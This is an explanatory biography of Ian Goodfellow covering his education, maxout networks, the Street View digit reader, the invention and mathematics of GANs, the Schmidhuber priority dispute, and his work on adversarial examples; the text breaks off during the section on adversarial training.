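# Ian Goodfellow: his career and work, from Stanford and Montréal to Google, OpenAI, Apple and Google DeepMind

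## Studies at Stanford and Montréal, to 2014

Ian Goodfellow (born 1987) is an American computer scientist who works on deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. He is best known for inventing generative adversarial networks (GANs) in 2014, a method in which two neural networks train against each other so that one of them learns to produce realistic data. He also did early research on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong, and he is the first author of the textbook *Deep Learning* (2016). His posts, in order:

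- To about 2010: bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science at Stanford University
- About 2010 to 2014: doctoral research at the Université de Montréal, with an internship at Google
- 2014 to March 2016: Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group
- March 2016 to March 2017: OpenAI, at that time a new non-profit laboratory
- March 2017 to 2019: Google again, latterly as senior staff research scientist, the title in Fortune's *Ian Goodfellow*
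- 2019 to 2022: director of machine learning in Apple's Special Projects Group
- July 2022 to about 2025: research scientist at DeepMind, from 2023 Google DeepMind (the date of his departure is uncertain)
- By mid-2026: co-founder of a startup that had not made its business public

### Neural networks and generative models

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns one list of numbers into another. For example, it might take the brightness of every pixel in an image and return ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The network is made of layers of units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function, called its activation function, to the sum. Without the activation function, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is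 just another weighted sum. The rectifier, an activation function that made deep networks much easier to train, leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Training sets a network's weights. The network processes an example with a known answer, and a formula measures how far its output is from that answer as a single number, the error. The gradient for each weight is the rate and direction in which the error changes when that weight increases slightly. If raising one weight by 0.01 raises the error by 0.002, the gradient for that weight is 0.2, and the training program lowers the weight a little. The backpropagation algorithm computes the gradients for all the weights together, working from the last layer to the first, and the program repeats the step many thousands of times on small random batches of examples. The same method can compute the gradient with respect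 to the input, such as how the error would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. Goodfellow's later work on adversarial examples depends on this. Researchers evaluate the trained network on test data that was not used in training. A network that does well on its training examples but badly on new ones has overfitted.

The digit reader above is a classifier, which attaches a label to an image. A generative model learns to produce new data resembling its training data. The traditional method is to choose the weights that make the training data as probable as possible. This is difficult for images because the probabilities of all possible images have to add up to one, and even at 28 by 28 pixels in pure black and white there are 2⁷⁸⁴ of them, far too many to sum over. Boltzmann machines, a family of generative models on which Goodfellow spent much of his doctorate, avoid the sum by sampling.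 The program starts from some image and repeatedly alters it at random, in line with the model's probabilities, until the results are typical of the model. In his doctoral thesis, *Deep learning of representations and its application to computer vision* (2014), Goodfellow noted that no theory predicts how many steps this takes, and that the process tends to get stuck for a while on one kind of image.

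### Stanford and Willow Garage

Goodfellow started at Stanford as a premedical student and worked on neuroscience. In 2006, as an intern at the US National Institutes of Health, he came across his first machine learning model, a program that classified events in recordings of the brain's electrical activity. He told his academic adviser about it, changed his major to computer science and began taking all of Andrew Ng's classes, he recalled in *Spotlight on our Alumni*, a profile by Mila, the Montréal AI institute that grew out of his doctoral laboratory.

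Until then he had thought that AI in practice meant video-game characters with scripted lines. Learning about linear regression and the mathematics of its errors in Ng's introductory course persuaded him that the field was "a real science" in which he could have a career, he told Ng in insideHPC's *Heroes of Deep Learning* (2017). He gave a more practical reason in The Batch's *Ian Goodfellow*, saying that computer science looked like "a faster path to impact more things" than working on medical applications one at a time.

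Goodfellow did independent research with Ng on the Stanford AI Robot, mostly computer vision with the older methods of machine learning. He turned to deep learning later, when he was a teaching assistant on Ng's course. One of the students, his friend Ethan Dreyfuss, had become interested in a paper by Geoffrey Hinton on deep belief networks, which use Boltzmann machines as building blocks. Over a winter break, the two built one of Stanford's first computers for running such models on graphics processors, working at Dreyfuss's mother's house and using their own money. Goodfellow told the interviewer Bhutani in 2018 that he knew graphics hardware from writing small games as a hobby. The laboratory paid for the next two or three machines. He came away convinced that the support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, had no future at scale, because it got slower as the training data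 grew and there were few ways to improve it on a fixed amount of data. RE.WORK, a conference organiser, lists him among the earliest members of Ng's deep learning group.

He spent his summers interning on Ng's robot project or at Willow Garage, a robotics startup near the campus. The Batch dates his time at Willow Garage to after the doctorate, but he told Mila it was during his Stanford years. In that period, he, Koenig and colleagues wrote a short paper on how people and robots communicate. *Help Me Help You* proposed that engineers should not only improve a robot's understanding of objects and language, but also design interfaces around how little the robot can take in, so that people can make up for its limits.

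### The doctorate and the thesis

Goodfellow applied to several doctoral programmes and was most interested in Hinton's laboratory and Yoshua Bengio's in Montréal. Bengio offered him a place, and Aaron Courville became his co-adviser. Bengio's laboratory, LISA, was small and exploratory. Deep learning "didn't really work yet", Goodfellow told Mila, and the group kept switching between quite different philosophies of how to make it work. He spent a lot of time on the group's open-source software, Theano and Pylearn2, which made it quick to try new ideas. A Google PhD Fellowship left him free to work on the software and to help Bengio write a textbook.

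The thesis consists of four articles, each with a new method for machine perception and a test of it on a computer vision task. Goodfellow described its aim as "a few small steps" toward general artificial intelligence. He was convinced that nearly all of a perception system should be learned, with very little designed by hand.

The first two articles concern generative models. Spike-and-slab sparse coding describes an image as a combination of a few features from a large set, each of which can be on or off and has a strength. Faster algorithms let the group run this model at a larger scale than anyone had before, and its features worked well for recognising objects when labelled examples were scarce. The second article concerns deep Boltzmann machines, which researchers previously had to train one layer at a time. Goodfellow and his co-authors trained all the layers together by hiding random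 parts of the data and having the model fill them in. With an added classifier, the new version misread 0.88% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST test set, compared with 0.95% for the standard one. It could also handle missing pixels, but it could not generate good samples, even though it was a generative model.

The field changed direction partway through this work. In 2012 Hinton's group introduced dropout, a training technique that let researchers train large classifiers on labelled data alone with little overfitting, and the last two articles reflect that change. The first two were based on the idea that a model which learns to represent the world will also classify better. Goodfellow wrote in his conclusion that this idea had, in the short run, "proven to be of little value", and collecting more labelled data worked better. He still thought generative models might be useful because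 they can fill in what is missing.

Biographies disagree about when he finished his PhD. The thesis's title page is dated April 2014, but Google's *Getting to Know a PhD* (2014), posted on its student blog on 3 June, still introduced him as a PhD candidate. Sources usually date the defence to September 2014, apparently because of a video of the presentation. Tanaka's *Ian Goodfellow's PhD Defense and the Quiet Death of Principled Probabilistic Models* (2026) lists the video as published on 3 September, so the defence took place on or before that day. Sources usually date the degree to February 2015, though KIBM, a brain research institute in San Diego, gives 2014.

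### Maxout networks

Dropout switches off a random selection of units at every training step, so each step trains a different thinned-out network. All of these networks share one set of weights. To make a prediction, the program runs the full network with its weights halved, which approximates averaging the thinned-out networks' predictions. Most people treated dropout as an add-on that modestly improves almost any network. In *Maxout Networks*, Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues (2013) asked what kind of network would suit it best.

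Their answer was a new activation function. An ordinary unit computes one weighted sum and bends it with a fixed function. A maxout unit computes several weighted sums and passes on the largest:

h(x) = max(z₁, z₂, …, zₖ), where zⱼ = wⱼ · x + bⱼ

Here x is the list of inputs, and each of the k sums has its own weights wⱼ and its own constant bⱼ. Take a unit with three sums and the inputs 2 and 1:

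- z₁ = (1 × 2) + (−1 × 1) + 0 = 1
- z₂ = (0.5 × 2) + (2 × 1) − 1 = 2
- z₃ = (−1 × 2) + (0 × 1) + 0.5 = −1.5

The unit outputs 2. If the second input changes from 1 to −1, the sums become 3, −2 and −1.5, and the unit outputs 3, now from the first sum. A plot of the output against the inputs is a surface of flat pieces joined at creases. Training determines where the creases lie, so each unit in effect learns its own activation function. For example, a unit with two sums is a rectifier if one of them is fixed at zero, and it outputs the absolute value of x if the sums are x and −x.

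This suits dropout for two reasons. First, halving the weights gives an exact average (a geometric mean) when the network is linear, and a maxout network is linear within each flat piece. In a test on MNIST, halving the weights came closer to the true average of many sampled sub-networks with maxout than with an older, curved activation function. Second, a maxout unit always passes a gradient back during training, because it always has a largest sum. A rectifier at zero passes none, and under dropout the rectifiers in the experiments fell to zero more often than they recovered.

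The group tested maxout on four standard image collections. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour photographs, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. SVHN contains single digits cropped from Google Street View. The table shows the share of test images each method misclassified.

| Test set | Best earlier result | Maxout with dropout |
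|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.47% | 0.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.98% | 11.68% |
| CIFAR-10, with shifted and mirrored training images | 9.50% | 9.38% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.51% | 38.57% |
| SVHN | 2.68% | 2.47% |

(The paper's text gives 9.35% for the third row.) These MNIST figures are for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. In a harder version of the task, where the method may not use the layout of the pixels, maxout reached 0.94%. That was the best result without preliminary generative training, but several methods that used it did better.

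Maxout's record on MNIST was only two mistakes better than the previous one, out of 10,000 test images. The improvement on CIFAR-10 was large, but maxout was not responsible for all of it, because the group had also changed how it prepared the images. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained rectifier networks of comparable size on images prepared the same way, those networks also beat the earlier record. Maxout still did better, and a rectifier network needed roughly k times as many weights to get close.

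Goodfellow came up with maxout, according to the thesis, and David Warde-Farley and Mehdi Mirza tuned some of the record-setting networks. Other groups soon applied maxout to speech recognition and to detecting whale calls. The records did not last. In *Batch-normalized Maxout Network in Network*, Chang and Chen (2015) combined maxout units with newer techniques and reported state-of-the-art results on MNIST and both CIFAR datasets.

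### Reading house numbers for Google Maps

During his doctorate Goodfellow was an intern with Google's Street Smart team in Mountain View, which wanted to read house numbers from Street View photographs so that Google Maps could place addresses exactly. The usual software did this in stages: find the digits, cut them apart, recognise each one. Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, gave all three jobs to a single network. (A separate detector still had to find the number in the full panorama and crop the picture around it.)

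The network condenses the cropped image into one list of features, which six small classifiers use. One estimates how many digits the number has, from none to five or "more than five", and the other five estimate the first digit, the second digit and so on. The network learns to locate the digits during training, without being programmed with their positions. The probability of a complete number is the probability of its length multiplied by the probabilities of its digits.

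An example in the paper, with made-up probabilities, shows a door with the number 175. The length classifier gives 0.9 to three digits and 0.09 to four, perhaps because the edge of the door looks a little like another digit. The digits 1, 7 and 5 each get 0.9 in their positions, and a 1 in fourth position gets 0.2. So 175 scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, about 0.66, while 1751 scores 0.09 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, about 0.013, and the program outputs 175. Each extra position needs its own classifier, so the method works only because house numbers are short.

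On the public SVHN photographs, the best network, which had eleven hidden layers, got 97.84% of single digits and 96.03% of whole numbers right. A number with one wrong digit counts as wrong, because it would send a map user to the wrong building. Human operators get about 98% right, so 96.03% was not good enough for a map. The team therefore had the program discard readings with a low probability. At a threshold that raises accuracy to 98%, it still reads 95.64% of the images. Google's internal collection was harder, with tens of millions of numbers from more than a dozen countries and many faulty labels. The network got 91% of whole numbers in that collection right, or 98% if it was allowed to skip 11% of the images.

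The system worked well enough to be put to use, and by the time of the paper it had read close to 100 million house numbers worldwide. It could read all the house numbers in France in under an hour. It helped Google Maps most in countries that had no other good source of address locations. The team also tried a similar network on reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from bots, and it solved 99.8% of the hardest distorted-text puzzles.

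Goodfellow claimed much less credit for the system than biographies tend to give him. In his thesis, he wrote that the team had the idea of using a single network before he arrived. He worked out the equations for training it and for choosing the most likely number, wrote that part of the code, and tuned the network on Google's internal photographs. After he left, his colleagues ran the experiments on the public data that produced the 97.84% and 96.03% figures. Maxout also played a small part, since the best network for the public data used it only in the first layer and the internal network did not use it.

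## The invention of generative adversarial networks in 2014 and what followed

### An argument in a bar

By May 2014 Goodfellow had handed in his thesis and was writing the textbook away from the laboratory. Around the 26th he went to a going-away party at a Montréal bar, held for him and Razvan Pascanu, a colleague leaving for DeepMind. In *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*, an interview with Bauman (2025) for the art publication Le Random, he said that some of his lab mates asked him for programming advice.

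The lab mates wanted to train a generative model of photographs by comparing statistics of its images with those of real ones. They planned to check the average brightness, then the correlation between every pair of pixels, then the product of every triplet of pixels. Pairs alone reveal little about whether a photograph looks realistic, so they needed the triplets. But an image of only 1,000 pixels has about 166 million triplets, and a graphics processor of the time had about 1.5 gigabytes of memory. Goodfellow told them that clever programming would not solve this and suggested having a second neural network learn a thousand or so features worth checking.

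His friends answered that training one network was hard enough without training another inside the same loop. Goodfellow still calls that "a fair objection". He told The Batch that he had once dropped a similar idea, using a discriminator to score a speech synthesis contest, because entrants could too easily have cheated by tuning their entries to that discriminator. In the bar he realised that the discriminator could keep learning while the generator did. He thinks having had a little to drink helped, because in the laboratory he might have talked himself out of the idea.

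He tried the idea when he got home. MIT Technology Review's *The GANfather* (2018) describes him coding "into the early hours", but by his own account it took about an hour. He used classifier code from an earlier paper as the discriminator and reversed a copy of it to make the generator. The only new part passed the learning signal from one network to the other. He also copied the old settings, such as the layer sizes, and the program worked the first time, which he attributes to luck. It produced recognisable MNIST digits after two minutes of training by one of his accounts and tens of minutes by another. Getting Boltzmann machines to that point had usually been a long struggle.

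The next day he emailed the digits to the laboratory and asked who wanted to write a paper with him. The deadline for NIPS, a leading machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, was about two weeks away. Seven people joined him: Jean Pouget-Abadie, Mehdi Mirza, Bing Xu, David Warde-Farley, Sherjil Ozair, Aaron Courville and Yoshua Bengio. Frédéric Bastien, who maintained Theano, rushed to finish a feature the group needed. Goodfellow worked through one night while writing the paper, which he justified at the time by saying that the work would be "bigger than Maxout".

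### How a GAN learns

The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, z, into a synthetic sample, G(z). The discriminator, D, takes a sample x and returns D(x), its estimate of the probability that x is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. A single formula, the value function, measures how well the discriminator is doing:

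V(D,G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, over real samples in the first term and over random inputs in the second, and log is the natural logarithm. Neither term can rise above zero, and V gets closer to zero as the discriminator's estimates get more accurate. Training changes the discriminator's weights to raise V and the generator's weights to lower it, which makes this a minimax game. The program repeats these steps:

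1. Draw a batch of real samples, and make a batch of synthetic ones by feeding random numbers to the generator.
2. Compute the gradient of V for each of the discriminator's weights, and change those weights a little to raise V.
3. Make a new synthetic batch and run it through the discriminator. Backpropagation goes back through the discriminator into the generator, and the program changes only the generator's weights, to lower V.

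The algorithm allows several discriminator updates for each generator update, but the group used one, which required the least computation. The generator never receives a real image and learns about the data only through the discriminator's gradients. Once trained, it makes an image in a single pass, without the long chain of random alterations that a Boltzmann machine needs.

To see where this process should lead, suppose that the generator stays fixed. Let p_data(x) be the probability of x in the real data and p_g(x) its probability in the generator's output. The part of V that depends on the discriminator's answer for x is

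p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x))

This is largest where its slope is zero, which happens when p_data(x)/D(x) equals p_g(x)/(1 − D(x)). Rearranging gives the best possible discriminator:

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

If an image is three times as common in the real data as in the generator's output, the best estimate is 0.75. Putting D* back into the value function gives

V(D*,G) = −log 4 + 2 × JSD(p_data, p_g)

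JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. The lowest value of V the generator can reach against the best discriminator is therefore −log 4, about −1.386, and only by reproducing the real distribution exactly. The best discriminator then outputs ½ for every sample, so V = log ½ + log ½ = −log 4.

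For example, suppose only two images are possible, A and B. In the real data, A has probability 0.8 and B has 0.2, while the generator produces each with probability 0.5.

- D*(A) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.62
- D*(B) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.29
- V = 0.8 log 0.62 + 0.2 log 0.29 + 0.5 log 0.38 + 0.5 log 0.71 ≈ −1.285

That is about 0.1 above the optimum. Because A gets the higher score, the next update makes the generator produce A more often, which is the right direction.

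In practice the group trained the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead of lowering the original loss, log(1 − D(G(z))). Early in training the synthetic images are so poor that the discriminator rejects them almost with certainty. The original loss is nearly flat at that point, so the generator gets hardly any gradient. The discriminator's last operation converts a raw score into a probability. If that probability is 0.01, a slight increase in the raw score changes the original loss at a rate of 0.01 and the replacement at a rate of 0.99, so the signal is about a hundred times stronger. Both versions have the same equilibrium, but with the replacement the two networks no longer raise and lower one shared quantity. Goodfellow acknowledged in his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) that the replacement is a practical fix without its own theory.

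The 2014 paper also contains a proof that the generator's distribution converges to the real one. The proof assumes that the discriminator reaches its best state at every step and that each update changes the generator's probabilities directly. Goodfellow and his co-authors wrote that "the proofs do not apply" to real training, which changes the generator's weights instead. One of the three reviewers, whose comments NIPS published, complained that the result "says nothing about realistic situations". The group replied that they had included the proof to show that the training criterion was sensible, as similar proofs do for other statistical methods. The same reviewer called the paper "quite preliminary" but recommended accepting it.

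### The 2014 experiments

The group trained GANs on MNIST, the Toronto Face Database (small greyscale photographs) and CIFAR-10. The discriminators used maxout units and dropout.

Comparing the results with other models was awkward, because a GAN can produce images but cannot calculate how probable a given image is. To estimate it, the group generated many samples, placed a small bell-shaped curve around each one, and added the curves together to get a rough probability distribution, called a Parzen window estimate. They then calculated the average log-likelihood of the test images, the logarithm of the probability density that this distribution gives them. Higher values are better, and the figures after ± are standard errors.

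| Model | MNIST | Toronto Face Database |
|---|---|---|
| Deep belief network | 138 ± 2 | 1909 ± 66 |
| Stacked contractive autoencoder | 121 ± 1.6 | **2110 ± 50** |
| Deep generative stochastic network | 214 ± 1.1 | 1890 ± 29 |
| GAN | **225 ± 2** | 2057 ± 26 |

The GAN had the best score on digits, but the stacked contractive autoencoder, an older type of network, scored higher on faces. The gap of 53 on faces is about as large as its statistical uncertainty, so it is weak evidence that the autoencoder was better. Goodfellow and colleagues used this measure because they knew of nothing better, but they warned that it has "somewhat high variance" and works poorly for data with many dimensions, such as images.

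Goodfellow and his colleagues described their images as "at least competitive" with those of existing methods but did not claim that they were better. They published randomly drawn samples beside the most similar training images to show that the network had not memorised its training data. Bing Xu produced the faces. Goodfellow was less impressed by these than one might expect, because the faces in the training photographs were all centred and facing forward, and even very simple methods did well on them. He told The Batch that the more varied CIFAR-10 pictures looked terrible but were "an exciting, new kind of crap".

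### Unstable training and mode collapse

Ordinary training reduces a single error, usually steadily. In a GAN, an update that helps one network can undo the other's progress. The two networks may oscillate for a long time without reaching equilibrium, and in 2016 Goodfellow considered this the biggest problem with the method. No theory showed whether GANs made of real neural networks should converge.

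The two-image example shows how this can happen. The discriminator scores A at 0.62 and B at 0.29. If the generator trains for too long against those fixed scores, its best strategy is to make only A. The discriminator then adapts. Its best score for A falls to 0.8 / 1.8, about 0.44, and its best score for B rises to 1, because every B is now real. The generator's best strategy is then to make only B, until the discriminator adapts again and the best strategy returns to making only A. Each switch improves the generator's result against the current discriminator. But once the discriminator has adapted to a generator that makes only A, V is about −1.237, which is worse for the generator than the initial −1.285.

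Researchers call this loss of variety "mode collapse". *Generative Adversarial Nets*, the 2014 paper, called it "the Helvetica scenario" and advised against training the generator too much without updating the discriminator. Total collapse is rare, according to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, but partial collapse is common. A generator might make many images with the same colours and textures, or several views of the same dog. Many people blamed the Jensen–Shannon divergence for mode collapse, and Goodfellow had believed that it also explained why GAN images were so sharp. By 2016 he doubted both explanations, because GANs trained to minimise other divergences made equally sharp images and collapsed in the same way.

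One remedy, the unrolled GAN, lets the generator's update account for how the discriminator will respond over its next few steps. Fully training the discriminator can take tens of thousands of steps, but looking ahead by ten or fewer noticeably reduced the collapse. At that time nobody had made this work on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, and GANs trained on it still produced images of animals with the wrong number of body parts.

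### Schmidhuber's claim of priority

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist known for his work on recurrent neural networks, argues that GANs are a version of ideas he published in the early 1990s. One of these is predictability minimization, in which one network turns data into a set of numbers and a second network tries to predict each number from the others. The first network learns to make its numbers unpredictable, so that each captures something independent about the data.

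The dispute began during peer review. One anonymous reviewer found the paper's basic ideas "quite interesting and appealing", but thought it might not yet be strong enough for the conference. The reviewer asked whether a GAN was essentially predictability minimization (PM) in reverse, and suggested that "inverse PM" might be a better name. The older method turns structured data into independent numbers, and a GAN does the reverse, starting from random ones. Goodfellow wrote in March 2017 that the reviewer was Schmidhuber.

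In the final paper, the group replied by listing three differences between GANs and predictability minimization. First, a GAN is trained entirely through competition, while in predictability minimization competition is an extra pressure on a network that has some other task. Second, a GAN's discriminator receives a complete image from the generator, while the older method compares single numbers. Third, a GAN is a minimax game, while predictability minimization is an ordinary optimisation problem with one quantity to minimise.

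Schmidhuber (2019) rejected the last point because in predictability minimization one network maximises the same quantity that the other minimises. He seems to be right about this. He also argued that GANs are a special case of his 1990 work on artificial curiosity, in which one network generates outputs, such as actions, and another learns to predict their effects. The first network is rewarded when the second predicts badly. On his account, this becomes a GAN if the "effect" of an output is 1 when it belongs to a given set and 0 when it does not. He conceded that none of the papers on predictability minimization had explicitly mentioned using it as a generative model.

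Goodfellow and Schmidhuber had also argued in public, during Goodfellow's tutorial at NIPS in 2016. Goodfellow said afterwards that he saw no significant connection between GANs and predictability minimization, and that he had always been willing to credit methods that were really related, such as noise-contrastive estimation, which trains a model to tell real data from noise. He asked the NIPS organisers whether a committee could judge the complaint, but they had no procedure for it. He and Schmidhuber planned a joint paper on the similarities and differences between the two methods, if they could agree on them, but Schmidhuber wrote his 2019 paper alone.

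Schmidhuber has a good case that he trained neural networks against each other long before 2014. His claim to GANs themselves is weaker, because their usefulness came from training a generator of realistic data with a discriminator that learns to tell real from fake. Olli Niemitalo published that idea in a 2010 blog post, where he proposed training a network to fill in missing parts of an image alongside a classifier that learns to spot the filled-in parts. He never built it, and doubts that Goodfellow had heard of it.

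### The spread of GANs and the problem of fakes

GANs attracted interest at once, but it took about a year for a follow-up, LAPGAN, to persuade Goodfellow that they would last. LAPGAN, by Remi Denton, Soumith Chintala and colleagues, builds an image in stages from coarse to fine. DCGAN, which Alec Radford and colleagues released in November 2015, generated larger images in one pass and made GANs popular. It also showed that arithmetic on the generator's inputs can change the image in meaningful ways. For example, taking the input for a man with glasses, subtracting the one for a man without glasses and adding the one for a woman without glasses produced a picture of a woman with glasses.

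By 2017 researchers at the chip company Nvidia were generating portraits of imaginary celebrities, some quite convincing. Physicists used GANs to speed up simulations of particle collisions, dentists used them to design crowns, and artists took them up too. Goodfellow had not foreseen programs such as CycleGAN, which can turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra without training on matching pairs. Goodfellow told Bauman that GANs have "imagination but not creativity", because their training rewards new examples of the same kind of thing and discourages anything else.

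Realistic synthetic images also make forgery easier. Goodfellow was often asked about this, and he tended to see it as an old problem getting worse faster. In MIT Technology Review's *AI Could Set Us Back 100 Years* (2017), he pointed out that people had been faking photographs with Photoshop for years. He called it "a little bit of a fluke, historically" that people could rely on video as evidence that something had happened. He thought societies might have to manage without such evidence again, as they had in the past.

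He did not expect technology alone to solve the problem. He told MIT Technology Review in 2018 that schools should teach critical thinking, for example through debating classes, where children learn how people build misleading arguments. The mathematics of GANs supports his doubts about detectors. If a generator matched the real distribution perfectly, even the best discriminator could only guess. Real generators are not perfect, so detection can still work, but a forger can use a published detector to train a better generator. In 2014 the perfect generator "sure seemed theoretical to most people", Goodfellow said in 2025, but by then some AI fakes had become very hard to spot.

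### After diffusion models

In the early 2020s diffusion models replaced GANs for most image generation. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time until an image appears. Each image takes many steps to make, but training is much more stable than a GAN's because there is only one network, with a fixed task. Goodfellow thinks his friends in the bar had identified the weakness that eventually counted against GANs, the need to train one network while training another. GANs contributed to the change when two artists, Ryan Murdock and Katherine Crowson, combined them with CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well an image matches a caption, to make some of the first openly available text-to-image programs.

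Discriminators are still part of many image generators. Stable Diffusion, for example, is a diffusion model that works on compressed images. Its developers used a discriminator to help train the network that compresses and restores those images.

In December 2024 the GAN paper received a NeurIPS Test of Time Award, which honours papers from the conference ten years earlier. The organisers normally choose one paper, but that year they also chose *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, by Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. By then other works had cited the GAN paper more than 85,000 times, according to Belgrave, Fan and colleagues (2024) in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards*. Warde-Farley gave the talk on the GAN paper.

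At the same conference, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline*, disputed the common view that GANs are inherently hard to train. Their model, R3GAN, uses a discriminator that judges how much more realistic a real image looks than a synthetic one, instead of scoring each image separately. Training also penalises the discriminator when small changes to an image sharply change its output. Huang and colleagues proved that training with this loss converges if it starts close enough to the equilibrium, and used the loss in place of the tricks that earlier GANs had needed to counter mode collapse.

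## Google Brain, OpenAI and the return to Google, 2014 to 2019

### Between Google and OpenAI

Goodfellow joined Google Brain in 2014, after his doctoral research in Montréal. He told Mila that he led Google Brain's "Red Team", a group that studied how attackers can make machine learning systems fail. He probably led it during his second period at Google, because the RSA Conference, a computer security event, describes the leader of such a group as a staff research scientist, the title he held in late 2017.

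In March 2016 he moved to OpenAI, which had opened three months earlier. He was an early employee, not a founder. OpenAI's post *Team++* welcomed him and several other new staff, including Alec Radford, the creator of DCGAN, and called GANs "a driver of excitement in generative modeling research". OpenAI was then focusing on unsupervised learning, which uses unlabeled data, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

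OpenAI paid Goodfellow more than $800,000 in 2016 and Ilya Sutskever, its top researcher, more than $1.9 million, according to tax forms it had to release as a non-profit. Metz (2018) reported these figures in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, a New York Times report that the Independent reprinted. Goodfellow's figure covers only about ten months but includes a signing bonus, according to the copy of the report on The Lowdown Blog (2018). MIT Technology Review reported in *AI experts' salaries are topping $1 million* that OpenAI spent $11 million in its first year, over $7 million of it on salaries and benefits.

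Goodfellow left OpenAI at the end of February 2017 and returned to Google Brain. He explained on Reddit that he had enjoyed his time at OpenAI, but that his research on adversarial examples and differential privacy meant he worked mostly with colleagues at Google. Some people online took the move as a sign that OpenAI cared less about security, though Goodfellow did not say so. Days before he left, OpenAI had published *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), a post he co-wrote that invited people interested in the subject to apply for jobs there.

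### The discovery of adversarial examples

Goodfellow began working on adversarial examples as a doctoral student. Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, had found that tiny changes to an image could make a neural network mislabel it. Goodfellow was one of the seven authors of the resulting paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) set a program the following problem:

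Find the smallest change r such that f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

Here x is the original image, f(x) is the label the network gives it, and l is a wrong label chosen in advance. The program found approximate solutions by adjusting the pixels over many steps. It succeeded with every network and image the group tried. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet recognition contest in 2012, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", although the changes were hard to see.

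Random changes lower a classifier's accuracy far less than adversarial ones. When the group added so much noise to MNIST digits that people could hardly read them, the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

Adversarial examples also transfer from one network to another. Examples made for one small network fooled another, with half as many units per layer, 20.3% of the time, while stronger random noise never did. An attacker can therefore build a substitute network, find examples that fool it, and try them on a system whose weights are secret.

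In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), the written version of a keynote talk, Goodfellow said that he coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write Szegedy's paper. He did not claim priority for the discovery. Battista Biggio and colleagues had worked on similar attacks at about the same time and published earlier in 2013. Goodfellow's timeline in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2017) starts with a 2004 paper on fooling spam filters.

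### The linear explanation

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like simple weighted sums. This was almost the opposite of earlier explanations. A year before, Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples lie in rare "pockets" scattered among ordinary images, and many people had blamed the networks' complexity.

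Consider a classifier that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker adds a change η to the inputs x, the score becomes

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

Suppose the attacker may change each input by at most ε. The most effective attack raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε, so that all the effects add up. With n inputs and weights that average m in size, the score moves by

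ε × m × n

For example, if there are 10,000 inputs, each shifted by 0.01, and the weights average 0.5 in size, the score moves by 0.01 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 50. Random noise of the same size is much less harmful because its effects mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by only about 0.5.

A deep network is more than a weighted sum, but researchers deliberately use nearly linear parts, such as rectifiers and maxout units, because they make training easier. The gradient therefore gives a good idea of how the network's error will change near the original image. Goodfellow and his co-authors used this to make adversarial examples cheaply, with the fast gradient sign method:

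η = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the error of a network with weights θ on an image x whose correct label is y. ∇ₓ J lists the gradient of that error with respect to each pixel, and "sign" keeps only whether each is positive or negative. If the gradients for three pixels are 3, −0.2 and 0.001, and ε is 0.007, the method changes the pixels by +0.007, −0.007 and +0.007. Backpropagation computes all the gradients in one pass, so the attack takes a single step.

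The paper's best-known example is a photograph of a panda that a Google network labelled a gibbon after the attack. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an article on common misconceptions, Goodfellow explained that the change was so small that it disappeared when the image was stored in the ordinary 8-bit format for publication.

On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the group used a much larger ε of 0.25. People can see this change but can still read the digits easily. A maxout network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The deep Boltzmann machine from Goodfellow's thesis misread 97.5% of adversarial digits, so learning to model the data was not enough to protect it. Combining twelve maxout networks did not help much either, with an error rate of 91.1%.

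The linear explanation also accounts for transfer, because networks trained on the same task learn similar weights. The group took adversarial examples made for the maxout network and gave them to a simple linear classifier. When both models got an example wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a radial basis function network, a much less linear model that responds only to inputs close to stored points.

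### Adversarial training

The cheap attack made it practical to train networks on adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues had already tried this, but finding each example took too much computation for extensive experiments. Goodfellow told Mila that he and Szegedy invented adversarial training together. In the 2014 version, the program minimises the average of two errors:

½ J(θ, x, y) + ½ J(θ, x + η, y)

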